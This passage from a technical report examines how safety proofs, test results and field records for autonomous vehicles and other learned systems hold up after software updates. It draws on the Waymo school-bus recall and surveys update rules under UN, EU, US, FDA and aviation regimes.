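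They consider even the 2% change larger overall than the changes from practical fine-tuning, which is encouraging. But compression is meant to preserve the model's answers, while engineers fine-tune a model for roadworks to change its answers there. The old proof is therefore likely to help least with the inputs that prompted the update.

Later results are mixed. *MUC-G4* (2025) found that parts of a proof carried over well to quantised networks but less well to pruned ones, and acknowledged that its overall speed might be unsatisfactory. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) studied templates for proving many properties of one unchanged network. An existing template method was up to 1.91 times as fast as working without templates on some networks and up to 14% slower on others. The paper's own tool, which predicts from a small sample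 whether templates will help, was on average 1.13 times as fast as the existing method.

The networks in these studies are small. The largest had 9,508 neurons in the work on incremental verification and 8,448 in the study by Das and colleagues. Randomised smoothing worked on ResNet-50, a standard network for classifying photographs, but gave only a probabilistic guarantee. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list a network with 138 million parameters among the problems set for competing verifiers, though this doesn't mean that any tool proved its properties. Vision transformers are a more complicated type of network, and the competing team that proposed them as a problem shrank its models to at most 76,000 parameters because larger ones are so hard to verify.

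### Proving a set of updates safe in advance

In *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025), Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues complete the proof before the model is updated. They calculate an interval for each weight so that any combination of weights within the intervals keeps the model's accuracy on its original task above a chosen level. Suppose a weight of 0.42 has an interval from 0.40 to 0.45. If fine-tuning raises it to 0.47, the software moves it back to 0.45. The updated model needs no new proof that it meets the accuracy level, whatever data or training method the engineers used.

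The guarantee concerns average accuracy, which engineers must estimate from a sample. With 10,000 held-out examples and 95% confidence, the allowance for sampling error is about 1.2 percentage points. To guarantee an error rate of at most 10%, the calculated worst-case error rate on those examples must be 8.8% or less. An average can also hide a regression. If roadworks make up 1% of the examples, the model could fail on all of them and lose only one percentage point of accuracy.

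In a deep network, the intervals for the early layers can become so narrow that those layers can learn almost nothing, because uncertainty about them grows as it passes through the network. In a test with ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues fine-tuned only the last layer.

### Proving a checker instead of the model

Engineers can also avoid proving anything about the learned model. In the Simplex architecture, a learned controller controls the system while a simple checker monitors the system's state. If the system gets too close to danger, the checker switches control to a simple, verified fallback controller. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the architecture was originally designed to let engineers test new controllers on safety-critical systems and update controllers while those systems were running.

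Suppose the fallback can brake at 4 m/s² after a delay of half a second. A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) then covers 10 m during the delay and 50 m while braking, so it needs 60 m to stop. The checker lets the learned controller do anything that leaves enough clear road to stop, and otherwise brakes. The argument doesn't depend on the controller's weights, so engineers can replace the controller every week without a new proof. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as limiting the learned controller's authority without trying to verify the controller.

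The drawback is that the learned controller may operate only where the fallback could still recover. On packed snow, the fallback might brake at only 2 m/s² and need 110 m to stop from the same speed. If engineers design the checker for snow, a car with 60 m of clear road has to slow to about 52 km/h even when the road is dry. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) describes a method that eases this restriction on a mobile robot by choosing among several fallback controllers according to the situation. Each decision took little computing time, 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst.

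The guarantee also keeps several assumptions:

- The checker must know the true state of the system. If a learned detector tells it how far away the next obstacle is, an update to that detector can invalidate the guarantee.
- The physical limits must be right. A checker that assumes dry-road braking will act too late on snow.
- The fallback must lead somewhere safe, which a stop in a motorway lane may not be.
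- The checker and fallback must not fail together with the learned part. *GURU* (2026) reports that in nuclear control systems, software faults shared by every identical copy are the main concern of this kind, and that the established defence is to use different designs.

The assumption about the car's surroundings is the hardest to satisfy on a road, because most cars detect obstacles with learned models. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the idea to perception as well as control. For example, a lidar sensor can detect something solid ahead without a learned model to identify it. But this kind of check would miss a closed lane with nothing in it, because recognising the closure requires interpreting cones and signs.

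An update can also increase the overall risk while the guarantee still holds. If a new controller approaches the limits twice as often, the fallback brakes twice as often, and each stop may endanger the car behind. Engineers can replace the controller without a new proof, but they still have to measure how often the fallback takes over.

### Why proofs rarely cover rain or roadworks

A permit refers to rain, fog or construction zones, while most proofs about image networks concern tiny changes to particular images. When Ugare and colleagues verified one network, they allowed each pixel to change by up to 2/255, or about 0.8% of its full range. Das and colleagues tested "geometric" changes, which were rotations of up to 2 degrees, contrast changes of up to 10% and brightness changes of up to 1%. A raindrop on the lens that darkens part of the image by 20% is outside all these ranges.

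Each proof covers only one image and others very close to it, so even ten thousand proofs will almost certainly not cover a picture of a wet street taken tomorrow. A proof that survives an update may therefore cover very little of the operating domain, both before and after the update.

The objection is weaker when a network's inputs are physical quantities. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks in the table have only five inputs, including the distance and direction of the other aircraft. A proof can cover every situation within a wide range of distances and speeds, and a pilot or regulator can understand that range.

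To verify a network that takes camera images, researchers can attach an image generator to the front of it. Kaulen and colleagues describe a competition problem in which the generator draws a vehicle at a given distance, with four other numbers controlling the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier treats the two as one network with five inputs and tries to prove that the estimate stays close to the true distance. Another problem uses a similar setup for an aircraft steering along a taxiway, with the aircraft's position and heading as inputs.

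This describes the region in terms closer to those people use, but the proof covers only images the generator can produce. If its training images contained no roadworks, it probably can't produce images of them. The numbers that control the surroundings also aren't labelled with words such as "rain", and the ranges in the competition problem were small. Engineers still need tests to show that real camera images resemble the generated ones.

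Another approach is to compare the old and new models directly. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern et al., 2024) proves that a pruned and retrained network behaves like the original across large parts of the input space, using a property that takes the network's confidence into account. This comparison doesn't require a definition of rain. If the two models give the same answers, the old model's test results in rain apply to the new one, which also makes the same mistakes. But after fine-tuning a model for roadworks, engineers would want it to agree with the old one everywhere except at roadworks, so they would still have to specify which images show roadworks.

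Cheng and Yan's region was also much larger than the surroundings of one image, because it was a single box around the features of all their images, plus a margin. As with the monitors built from such boxes, software can check whether each new image falls inside it, so the proof has a clear boundary without anyone having to define conditions such as rain. But the same set of acceptable outputs has to apply to every image in the region, so a steering point can be inside that set and still be wrong for the bend ahead.

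Proofs about camera networks tend to establish either a strong property in a small region or a weak one in a large region. For the closed lanes on U.S. Route 101, engineers could plausibly prove that a car brakes whenever its sensors report a closure within stopping distance, and that proof could survive many updates to the planning software. But engineers have to test whether the sensors recognise a row of cones at night, and repeat those tests whenever they retrain the detector.

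## Which test results and field records survive a software update

Repeating every test after every update would take too long, so companies reuse some evidence from earlier versions and need to know which results still apply. A 2025 Waymo update illustrates the problem. It introduced a regression that the company found only after the release was on the road.

### An update that made cars pass school buses

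In the United States, a school bus flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign while children get on or off. Other drivers must stop until the signals end.

Waymo's cars also had a feature that made them move on if they were blocking a priority vehicle, such as a public bus or school bus. The feature caused no known trouble at school buses until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on while the bus's signals were still active.

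Waymo gave this account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form it used to notify the federal regulator, NHTSA. Most of the dates below come from that report.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the faulty release |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the release broadly |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on before the stop arm retracts. Waymo's field monitoring picks this up, and engineers later identify it as the first known case |
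| October | Engineers look into a rise in such events, find the cause and write a fix |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after media reports |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to release the fix ahead of the normal schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix in stages |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, which covers 3,067 vehicles |

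Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for this behaviour and no collisions. It began installing the fix 44 days after the first known event and finished 56 days after that event. If the fault was new in August, going back to the previous release would have removed it sooner, but would also have undone any improvements in the new release. The recall report doesn't mention this option.

Austin's school district wanted Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were traveling to and from school. In a 24 November email, an NHTSA official cited the district's count of 19 incidents and asked Waymo whether it would comply (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo declined. It said the updated cars already did better than human drivers in this situation, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*.

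### Incidents after the fix

The district reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo said its software updates had resolved the problem. Some of those cars may not have had the fix yet, since installation took until 17 November. The installation delay can't explain an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026, described in NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

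An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children and sent its remote staff a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An employee in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus during that stop.

The recall addressed cars that moved off to avoid blocking a bus, but this car moved off because a person gave it a wrong answer. An engineer who replayed the autumn's incidents on the new software might have found all of them corrected, even though cars were still passing school buses. After a fix, engineers therefore need to test the whole safety claim, which here is that cars stay stopped for school buses, and not just the fault they repaired.

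On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March", quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

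The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them came after it, because the periods differ in length. For example, if the faulty release caused 15 incidents in its two months of wide use and the cars had another 20 in the six months after the fix, the monthly rate would have fallen from 7.5 to 3.3. NHTSA keeps the total confidential, so outsiders can't calculate the real rates. Waymo's reply is also hard to assess, because schools were closed for part of the time since March and a car gets a citation only if somebody records what it did.

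Rivers reported on 30 November 2026 that Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, partly because they also failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

### How far a new release has to drive

The strictest way to approve an update is to treat it as a new system and wait for it to build up its own record. The rule of three (3/n) gives the distance this takes. One failure raises the 3 to about 4.7, and two raise it to 6.3. The table applies the rule to an imaginary fleet that covers 900,000 km a day without a failure.

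| Limit on the failure rate | Distance needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per million km | 3 million km | 3.3 days |
| 1 per 10 million km | 30 million km | 33 days |
| 1 per 100 million km | 300 million km | 333 days |
| 1 per billion km | 3 billion km | 9.1 years |

Releases don't usually last that long. Waymo's August release and its replacement are dated 77 days apart. If the imaginary fleet had used one release for all 77 days, it would have covered 69 million km, enough to support an upper limit of about 1 failure per 23 million km. That limit is useful for minor collisions but not for the rarest and worst crashes.

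Distance driven is also a poor measure of testing for a fault that appears only in one situation. Suppose each car meets a school bus with active signals once every 10,000 km, and the fleet has 90 such encounters on a school day. The fleet would need 3,000 encounters without a failure, or 33 school days, to show that the cars fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000. Waymo presumably did much of its road testing of the August release during the summer holidays, when its cars would have met very few school buses.

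### Whether to discard, keep or discount the old record

Suppose an old release drove 300 million km without a certain kind of failure, and its replacement has driven 3 million km without one. The upper limit we can put on the new release's failure rate depends on how much of the old record still applies to it.

| Treatment of the old record | Distance counted | Limit supported |
|---|---|---|
| Discard it | 3 million km | 1 per million km |
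| Count a tenth of it | 33 million km | 1 per 11 million km |
| Keep all of it | 303 million km | 1 per 101 million km |

Discarding the record is the safest choice if the update could have changed anything. But the company would lose its evidence every time it fixed a fault, and might put off fixes to avoid that. It also could never show that the system meets a strict limit without leaving the software unchanged for most of a year.

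Keeping the whole record makes sense for parts the update didn't change, such as the brakes. For behaviour the update did change, the old record can be badly misleading. For example, any record of Waymo's cars waiting properly for school buses before August 2025, though accurate for the old release, was misleading about the new one.

Discounting is more realistic, but the weight of a tenth is arbitrary. A sensible weight would be close to 1 for some claims about the car and close to 0 for others, and the old record alone isn't enough to determine it.

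### Replacing a system with a "thought-to-be-better" one

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, avoid choosing a weight. They ask how confident an assessor is that the new system is no worse than the old one. Their typical case is a system that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. They measure its reliability by p, the probability that it fails when something calls on it to act. The assessor's confidence is

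c = P(p_new ≤ p_old).

An assessor can rarely justify a complete probability distribution for p. The method therefore uses only the few beliefs that the assessor can defend. It considers every distribution consistent with them and takes the one that gives the worst expected value of p_new. If the assessor knows p_old exactly and nobody has tested the new system, the result is

expected p_new ≤ 1 − c(1 − p_old).

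If the old release failed in 1 of 1,000 encounters with school buses and the assessor is 90% confident that the new one is no worse, the worst-case expected failure rate is 1 − 0.9 × 0.999 = 0.1009, or about 1 in 10. The rate is this high because the method assumes that if the new release is worse, it fails every time.

Successful tests soon rule out anything that extreme. The table shows the worst-case expected number of failures per million demands after the new system has run a given number of tests without failing. In every row, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails no more than 1,000 times per million demands.

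| Chance that the old system never fails | Confidence that the new one is no worse | After 10 tests | After 1,000 tests | After 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not stated | 90% | 5,130 | 1,040 | 1,000 |
| Not stated | 100% | 1,350 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 90% | 4,700 | 360 | 37 |
| 50% | 100% | 850 | 270 | 28 |

In the top two rows, the figure never falls below 1,000, no matter how many tests the new system passes. This is because the least favourable distribution consistent with the assessor's beliefs gives a lower failure rate zero probability, and passing tests cannot raise that probability. If the assessor believes that the old system may be perfect, the figure falls to 37 after 10,000 tests.

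That belief helps the new system only through c. If the assessor is 90% sure that the new system is no worse than the old one and 50% sure that the old one is perfect, there must be at least a 40% chance that both are perfect (0.9 + 0.5 − 1). If the assessor is only 50% sure of each, the chance that both are perfect could be zero, and the floor of 1,000 would apply again. The favourable results therefore depend on assuming that the new system is no worse than an old one that may have had no faults.

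That is plausible for a simple shutdown system, but nobody believes that a robotaxi's software is perfect as a whole. An assessor might believe it of one narrow function, such as staying stopped for a school bus, but would have to defend c for that function. Waymo could have been right that the August release was no worse overall and still wrong about school buses. For example, if the release prevented 20 minor collisions but caused 12 cars to pass a school bus, total failures would have fallen.

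Littlewood and colleagues know of no case of anyone quantifying c. For a bug fix, they suggest 0.5 as a cautious value, since programmers are more likely to improve a program than to make it worse. They also warn that a new component can be more reliable by its own specification and still make the system less reliable. Waymo's new prediction method may be an example, because it could have been more accurate on average while triggering the old feature for priority vehicles at the wrong moment.

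The paper also warns against the apparently cautious shortcut of starting with the probability distribution for the old system's failure rate and updating it with the new system's test results. This is too optimistic even if the new system is certainly no worse than the old one. In one of the paper's examples, the old system is expected to fail about 1,000 times per million. After 100,000 successful tests, the shortcut gives about 9 failures per million for the new system, while the conservative method gives 26. The shortcut treats successful tests as evidence that the new system is much better, although the assessor has claimed only that it is no worse.

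With less confidence, the old record may not help at all. In a similar example with c at 90%, the conservative method needs 100,000 successful tests to reach an expected rate of 114 failures per million. A conventional calculation that ignores the old system needs about 40,000 to support the same rate with 99% confidence. The results aren't strictly comparable, since the first rate is a worst-case average and the second is a confidence limit, but the gap is a good reason to distrust a safety case that relies on a vague belief in improvement.

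The same mathematics should apply when the system stays the same and its surroundings change. Then c is the confidence that the new surroundings are no more demanding than the old ones. Littlewood and colleagues mention the inertial platform of the Ariane 4 rocket, which engineers reused on Ariane 5 because they wrongly believed the new rocket would be no more demanding.

### Tracing what an update affects

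Engineers can use a change-impact analysis to decide which safety claims need new evidence. They list the part they changed, every part that uses its output, every part that uses the output of those parts, and so on. They can keep the old evidence for a claim only if the claim depends on none of the listed parts.

For the August release, the analysis would have traced the effect of the new predictions on the judgement that the car was blocking a priority vehicle, and then on the decision to move off. Engineers who listed only the code they had edited would have missed this, because the feature for priority vehicles already existed. But a more thorough analysis would have had the drawback of marking most of the car's behaviour as affected, since nearly every decision a car makes in traffic uses predictions about other road users.

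The table shows what might remain usable after a change to the prediction method.

| Evidence from the old release | Use after the change |
|---|---|
| Tests of brakes and steering | Keep |
| Tests of whether the cameras detect a stop arm | Keep, if the detector is the same |
| Recordings from the sensors | Keep, and run the new software on them |
| Results of test scenarios in traffic | Discard, and run the scenarios again |
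| Crashes per million km | Keep as a standard to compare with, not as the new release's own rate |
| Response times of remote staff | Keep, unless cars now ask for help more often |

The analysis identifies which tests to repeat but does not predict their results. It also finds only the connections that engineers know about. A learned model may have no separate parts to trace, because one set of weights serves many purposes.

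### Replay and simulation

Regression testing means rerunning old tests on a new version. For a car, the cheapest form is replay, in which engineers feed recorded sensor data to the new software and check what it would have done.

Replay becomes unreliable once the new software acts differently from the old. If it brakes where the old software kept going, the rest of the recording no longer shows what the sensors would have picked up, and the recorded driver behind can't react. A simulator solves this by replacing the other road users with models that respond to the car, but the result depends on how realistic those models are. If simulated pedestrians always wait at the kerb, for example, a car that sets off too early will look safe.

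Replay would have suited the school-bus fault well, because the mistake happens at the first moment the two versions differ. In a hypothetical recording, the old software waits 20 seconds for the stop arm to retract. If the new software commands the vehicle to move after 8 seconds, it has already failed, and the replay can end there. If the fault appeared in 1% of encounters, 300 such recordings would have given a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

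But the recordings would have had to include encounters that went well. Companies naturally replay past incidents to check that they don't recur, but a new fault has no past incidents. The engineers would also have needed a rule that flags any movement while a stop arm is out. Without that rule, a comparison of average waiting times might have made the new release look more efficient.

### Releasing an update in stages

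A company can install an update on a few cars first and extend it to the rest if nothing goes wrong. This limits the harm a fault can do, but the fault takes longer to show up in a small group of cars.

Suppose the imaginary fleet puts a release on 1% of its cars, and the release fails in 1% of encounters with school buses. Those cars have about 18 encounters in four school weeks, so the chance that the fault appears at least once is about 17%. The whole fleet has 90 encounters a day, so once every car has the release, the chance of at least one failure on the first day is about 60%.

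The dates in the Waymo case fit this pattern. The release was nearly a month old when Waymo deployed it broadly in mid-September, and the first known event came about a week later. A company can improve its chances by sending the first updated cars, with test drivers, to the situations the change-impact analysis marked as affected. Here, that would have meant driving past schools in the morning and afternoon.

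Staged release also depends on someone recognising a failure. A car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone doesn't set off a crash sensor. Waymo's monitoring found the event of 22 September, but it took the company until October to notice that the rate had gone up and trace the cause.

### Whether Waymo's approval process could have caught the fault

In May 2025, three months before the August release, Waymo described how it approves a release. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria, each with an owner who reports on the candidate release. A steering committee of senior managers reviews the reports and makes a recommendation, and the Safety Board decides.

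The board also decides how to deploy the release. It can exclude a new condition, such as denser fog, from the operating domain, limit the fleet's total mileage, divide the mileage among cities, and set the pace of a staged rollout.

The evidence for a candidate release combines tests of that release with road data from earlier releases that "remain behaviorally relevant and in scope". In effect, experts judge how far to discount the older data. The paper gives no weights or numerical targets, so outsiders can't tell how much of the support for a release comes from earlier ones.

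A process like this presumably approved the August release. The table considers how the most relevant criteria would apply to the school-bus fault.

| Criterion | What it examines | Could it reveal the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards, including those from poorly specified behaviour | Yes, if someone considered how the new predictions affect the priority-vehicle feature |
| Predicted collision risk | Collision rates compared with human drivers and earlier releases | Unlikely, since passing a bus rarely leads to a collision |
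| Impeded progress | Improper stops and delays to other vehicles | No, and it might favour a car that moves off sooner |
| Rules of the road | Scores on test scenarios, and rates of violations for selected rules | Yes, if the tests included long waits at school buses |
| Vulnerable road users | Notable events near pedestrians and cyclists | Perhaps, if a child was close by in the recordings |
| Field safety | Problems on the road after release | Yes, and Waymo's monitoring did find it |

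The criterion on rules of the road had the best chance of catching the fault before release. But it requires minimum scores across groups of scenarios, and a release can score well on a group even if it fails one scenario. If a group contained 50 scenarios and the release failed only the long wait at a school bus, it would still score 98%.

A stricter approach lets certain failures block a release outright. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) proposes ending the evaluation as soon as a system fails a test of a fixed requirement, and weighing likelihood against severity only for systems that pass. Favarò and colleagues, by contrast, say no criterion formally takes priority over the others, although single events have blocked deployments.

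Waymo has a reason not to let every failed test block a release. If a release has to pass 2,000 scenarios and each has a 0.1% probability of failing by chance, the probability of at least one failure is 86%. Most releases would be held up, including those that prevent crashes. Fixed requirements are therefore practical only for a short list of rules, but staying stopped while children cross the road is a strong candidate.

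A test for regressions has to compare each behaviour with the previous release, not with human drivers. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and five of them did so in front of the Waymo car on 12 January. A new release can pass buses illegally less often than human drivers do and still do it much more often than the release it replaces.

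In the January incident, the Waymo car stopped correctly and requested help, but the person who answered made a mistake. Testing only the software would have missed this cause, even under a fixed requirement on school buses. To catch such a mistake before release, Waymo would have to include its remote staff in the test and repeat the test when it changes the questions the cars send or the people who answer them.

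## Which changes require a new approval under current rules

Waymo did not need federal permission for the August 2025 release that led its cars to pass stopped school buses. Under European rules, the company would first have had to decide whether the change affected its approval and, if so, contact the approval authority before installing it. An American maker of diagnostic software might have had a comparable change approved years in advance. The regimes differ in what they count as a relevant change, who decides whether an update is one, and whether the check comes before or after release.

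### Updates under type approval

UN Regulation 156 adapts type approval, which was designed for cars that left the factory finished, to cars whose software keeps changing. An authority applies the regulation mainly by approving the manufacturer's procedure for handling updates. Britain's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, describes the process in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* as an audit in which its staff assess the company's management system and interview the people who run it. The resulting certificate lasts at most three years, according to the text in Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156*. The authority can recheck the company at any time and withdraw the certificate, but existing vehicle approvals stay valid if the certificate only expires.

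Once certified, the manufacturer sorts its own updates. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) requires it to consider whether

- entries in the documents behind the approval will need to change
- test results no longer cover the vehicle after the modification
- a change to the vehicle's functions will affect its type approval.

If an update affects the approval, the authority must grant an extension or a new approval before the manufacturer updates cars already on the road, according to Zastrow's (2021) slides for the carmaker Stellantis. The manufacturer can release other updates without asking the authority. It must still record what each one was for, which functions the update may affect, and whether the manufacturer sought approval, so that an auditor can later question a decision not to seek it.

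The second of those criteria is hard to apply to a learned model, because retraining changes most of a network's weights and the authority tested the network with the old ones. On a strict reading, the old test results do not cover the new network, so every retraining must go back to the authority. A looser reading lets the manufacturer rely on the old results if it can argue that the new network behaves equivalently, but it can find that out only by repeating much of the testing. The regulation sets no numerical limit on how much the behaviour may differ.

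It does require a process for identifying how an updated system interacts with other systems. Such a process could have revealed the connection between Waymo's new predictions and the old feature for priority vehicles, but an audit can confirm only that the company has the process, not that its engineers will spot the right connection.

Manufacturers label approval-relevant software with a number that identifies what the authority approved. The number has to change only when an update leads to an extension or a new approval. Two cars with the same number may therefore run different releases, so the number is a poor substitute for the version V in a safety claim. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a newer series of the regulation makes these numbers compulsory for updates after a car's registration. Manufacturers may also seek separate approvals for registered cars and new ones where the rules or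 the hardware have since changed. Without that option, a fix for a five-year-old car could have to meet requirements written for this year's model.

### EU rules for driverless vehicles

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of driverless vehicles in the EU. It covers passenger or goods transport in a predefined area, trips along a fixed route, and automated parking. The manufacturer's application must describe the operating domain, the sensors, the software architecture and the tests.

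Enlarging the operating domain changes the approved documents, so the manufacturer must report it under Regulation 2018/858, the EU's general type-approval law. The authority then decides whether to revise the paperwork, extend the approval after further checks, or require a new approval. Retraining a network is less clear-cut. Vehicles stop being the same type if they differ in essential aspects such as the "system characteristics and design" of the driving system, and new weights in a network with the same structure might or might not count as such a difference.

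The definition of unreasonable risk is also loose for updates, because it compares the overall level of risk with that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations within the domain. An update could make cars worse at handling school buses but better at everything else, and the overall risk might still fall.

A company can temporarily restrict its cars, for example by lowering their top speed, without redefining the operating domain, because the regulation treats such limits as part of the system's strategy for handling difficult conditions. This is sensible, since companies should not have to wait for permission to be more careful.

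Most driverless vehicles could initially get EU approval only in small series, with no more than 1,500 registrations of a type per year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted that limit for automated parking in March 2026. It also requires the operating manual to include a process for assessing planned changes to the domain, which in a car park might be a closed ramp or a new row of pillars. This is easier to require of a car park than of a city, because someone runs the car park and knows about building work beforehand. The manufacturer remains solely responsible for compliance even when another company operates the system.

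### The UN's global regulation

Until 2026 the UN had no general regulation for automated driving, only narrower ones such as Regulation 157 on lane keeping. In June, its forum for vehicle rules approved common safety requirements and a shared method of validation, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. The text for countries that use type approval is Regulation 185, which is not yet in force as of December 2026. Under a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), governments have six months, until late January 2027, to object. The regulation will be adopted and take effect unless more than a fifth of them object.

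A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation 26, is open to countries without type approval. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country that signed the underlying agreement is expected to start bringing some or all of the regulation into national law, or to explain why it can't. The vote in Geneva did not change what an American manufacturer has to do.

According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), both texts rely more on the company's safety management, its safety case and its monitoring of cars in service than on fixed tests. This suits a system that meets more situations than any test track can reproduce, but it makes updates harder to check. A braking test can be repeated after an update and gives a clear pass or fail. Deciding whether a safety case of several hundred pages still holds takes judgement, and the company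 that wrote it will usually be the first to make that decision.

Work on the rules continues. In May 2026 the UN's working party on automated vehicles was seeking three more years for the group that drafted them, GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports, to deal with items left over after June. Some governments have started to stake out positions, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises:

- The Netherlands proposed in October 2026 that authorities assess how a company manages its AI, from data to change control, which would avoid re-approving model updates.
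- Japan wants the next phase to consider "end-to-end" systems, in which one model does everything from perception to decisions. It is concerned that investigators can't see why such a model acted as it did.
- Britain pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching provision for assessing them.

The Dutch and Japanese papers conflict. Under Regulation 156, a manufacturer is expected to say which functions an update may affect. Engineers can work on that question when detection, prediction and planning are separate modules. If a single model does all three, the answer after any retraining is probably "all of them", and a rule that exempts model updates would then exempt nearly every change to how the car drives.

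### California and the US federal government

California ties its permits to the operating domain. Waymo needed new approval from both the DMV and the Public Utilities Commission's staff each time it wanted to take passengers into a new area.

The public permit lists vehicle makes, model years and conditions but no software release, so using a retrained detector in the same cars on the same roads changes nothing on that list. Waymo needs permission to drive one street beyond its mapped area, even with software that has driven millions of miles, but it can replace the software it uses throughout that area without changing the permit's terms.

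A practical argument for this is that anyone can check whether a car is outside its area, while a regulator would struggle to evaluate a new release every few weeks. The DMV can also demand information and restrict a permit afterwards, as it did with freeways in November 2026.

Under federal law, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so they don't need NHTSA's approval for a new software release or a larger operating domain. Recalls address defects afterwards. In the school-bus case, Waymo had already put the corrected software in its cars when it filed the recall.

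Recalls let manufacturers install a fix without waiting for official approval, but the fault is discovered on public roads. NHTSA is preparing new voluntary guidance on automated driving, which may include chapters on safety cases, roadworks and improvements after deployment. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027.

### Medical devices and plans approved in advance

Most AI medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews before sale go through a procedure called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A later change needs a new submission if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change in the intended use. The manufacturer decides whether a change meets these criteria and documents the decision. Retraining a diagnostic network will often require a new submission,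 because retraining is usually meant to change the diagnoses.

To avoid a submission for each retraining, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. Congress gave these plans an explicit legal basis in December 2022. The FDA's final guidance for AI, issued in December 2024, recommends three parts:

1. A description of modifications, which lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
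2. A modification protocol, which sets out how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update, including the criteria that a new version has to meet.
3. An impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

The manufacturer may then make the listed changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the protocol and the new version passes.

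Suppose a company sells software that finds a lung disease in scans, and plans to retrain it for a new brand of scanner. The plan might require the retrained version to find at least 90% of cases. If the company tests it on 200 patients with the disease, finding 180 would not be convincing, because a version slightly below 90% could do as well by luck. The software would have to find about 188 for the company to be 95% confident that it meets the requirement. The FDA can check this calculation before the new version exists.

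Caption Guidance, which helps medical staff without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart, is an early example of a product the FDA authorised with a plan for later modifications. The authorisation came in February 2020, nearly three years before the law covered such plans.

A plan cannot cover a change to a device's intended use, so the company would need a new submission if the lung software were to start looking for tumours. It would also need one for a change that the plan doesn't list and that would ordinarily require a submission, and generally for a change to the plan itself. The company can't release a retrained version under the plan if that version fails its criteria, even if it is much better in other respects.

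### Aviation

Under European aviation law, every change to an approved design needs approval, and who gives it depends on whether the change is minor or major. A change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness, and major otherwise. A design organisation with the right privileges can approve minor changes itself, while major ones generally go to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. Retraining a network that finds the runway during landing would be hard to classify as minor unless the crew relied very little on its output.

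The agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that engineers train before approval and then freeze, but not models that keep learning in operation. In November 2025 the agency published NPA 2025-07, its first formal proposal on trustworthy AI in aviation, for consultation. The proposal is not binding, and it does not allow an aircraft to retrain its own runway detector between flights.

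Airlines could still collect images in service, and engineers could use them to train a better model on the ground. But the better model would be a design change and would need approval before anyone flew with it. This slows improvement but ensures that two aircraft with the same approved configuration have the same model. If the models learned in service, they would gradually diverge, and engineers would learn less and less about the other aircraft from testing one.

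### "Substantial modification" in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act mostly leaves cars and aircraft to their own laws, though lawmakers are to take the Act's requirements into account when they amend those laws. The Act applies directly to other "high-risk" uses, such as software that ranks job applicants. Before selling such a system, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check against requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight. For most of these uses, the provider does the assessment itself, without an outside body.

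The Act requires a new assessment for a substantial modification, which it defines as a change after release that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose. A customer who makes such a change to someone else's high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties.

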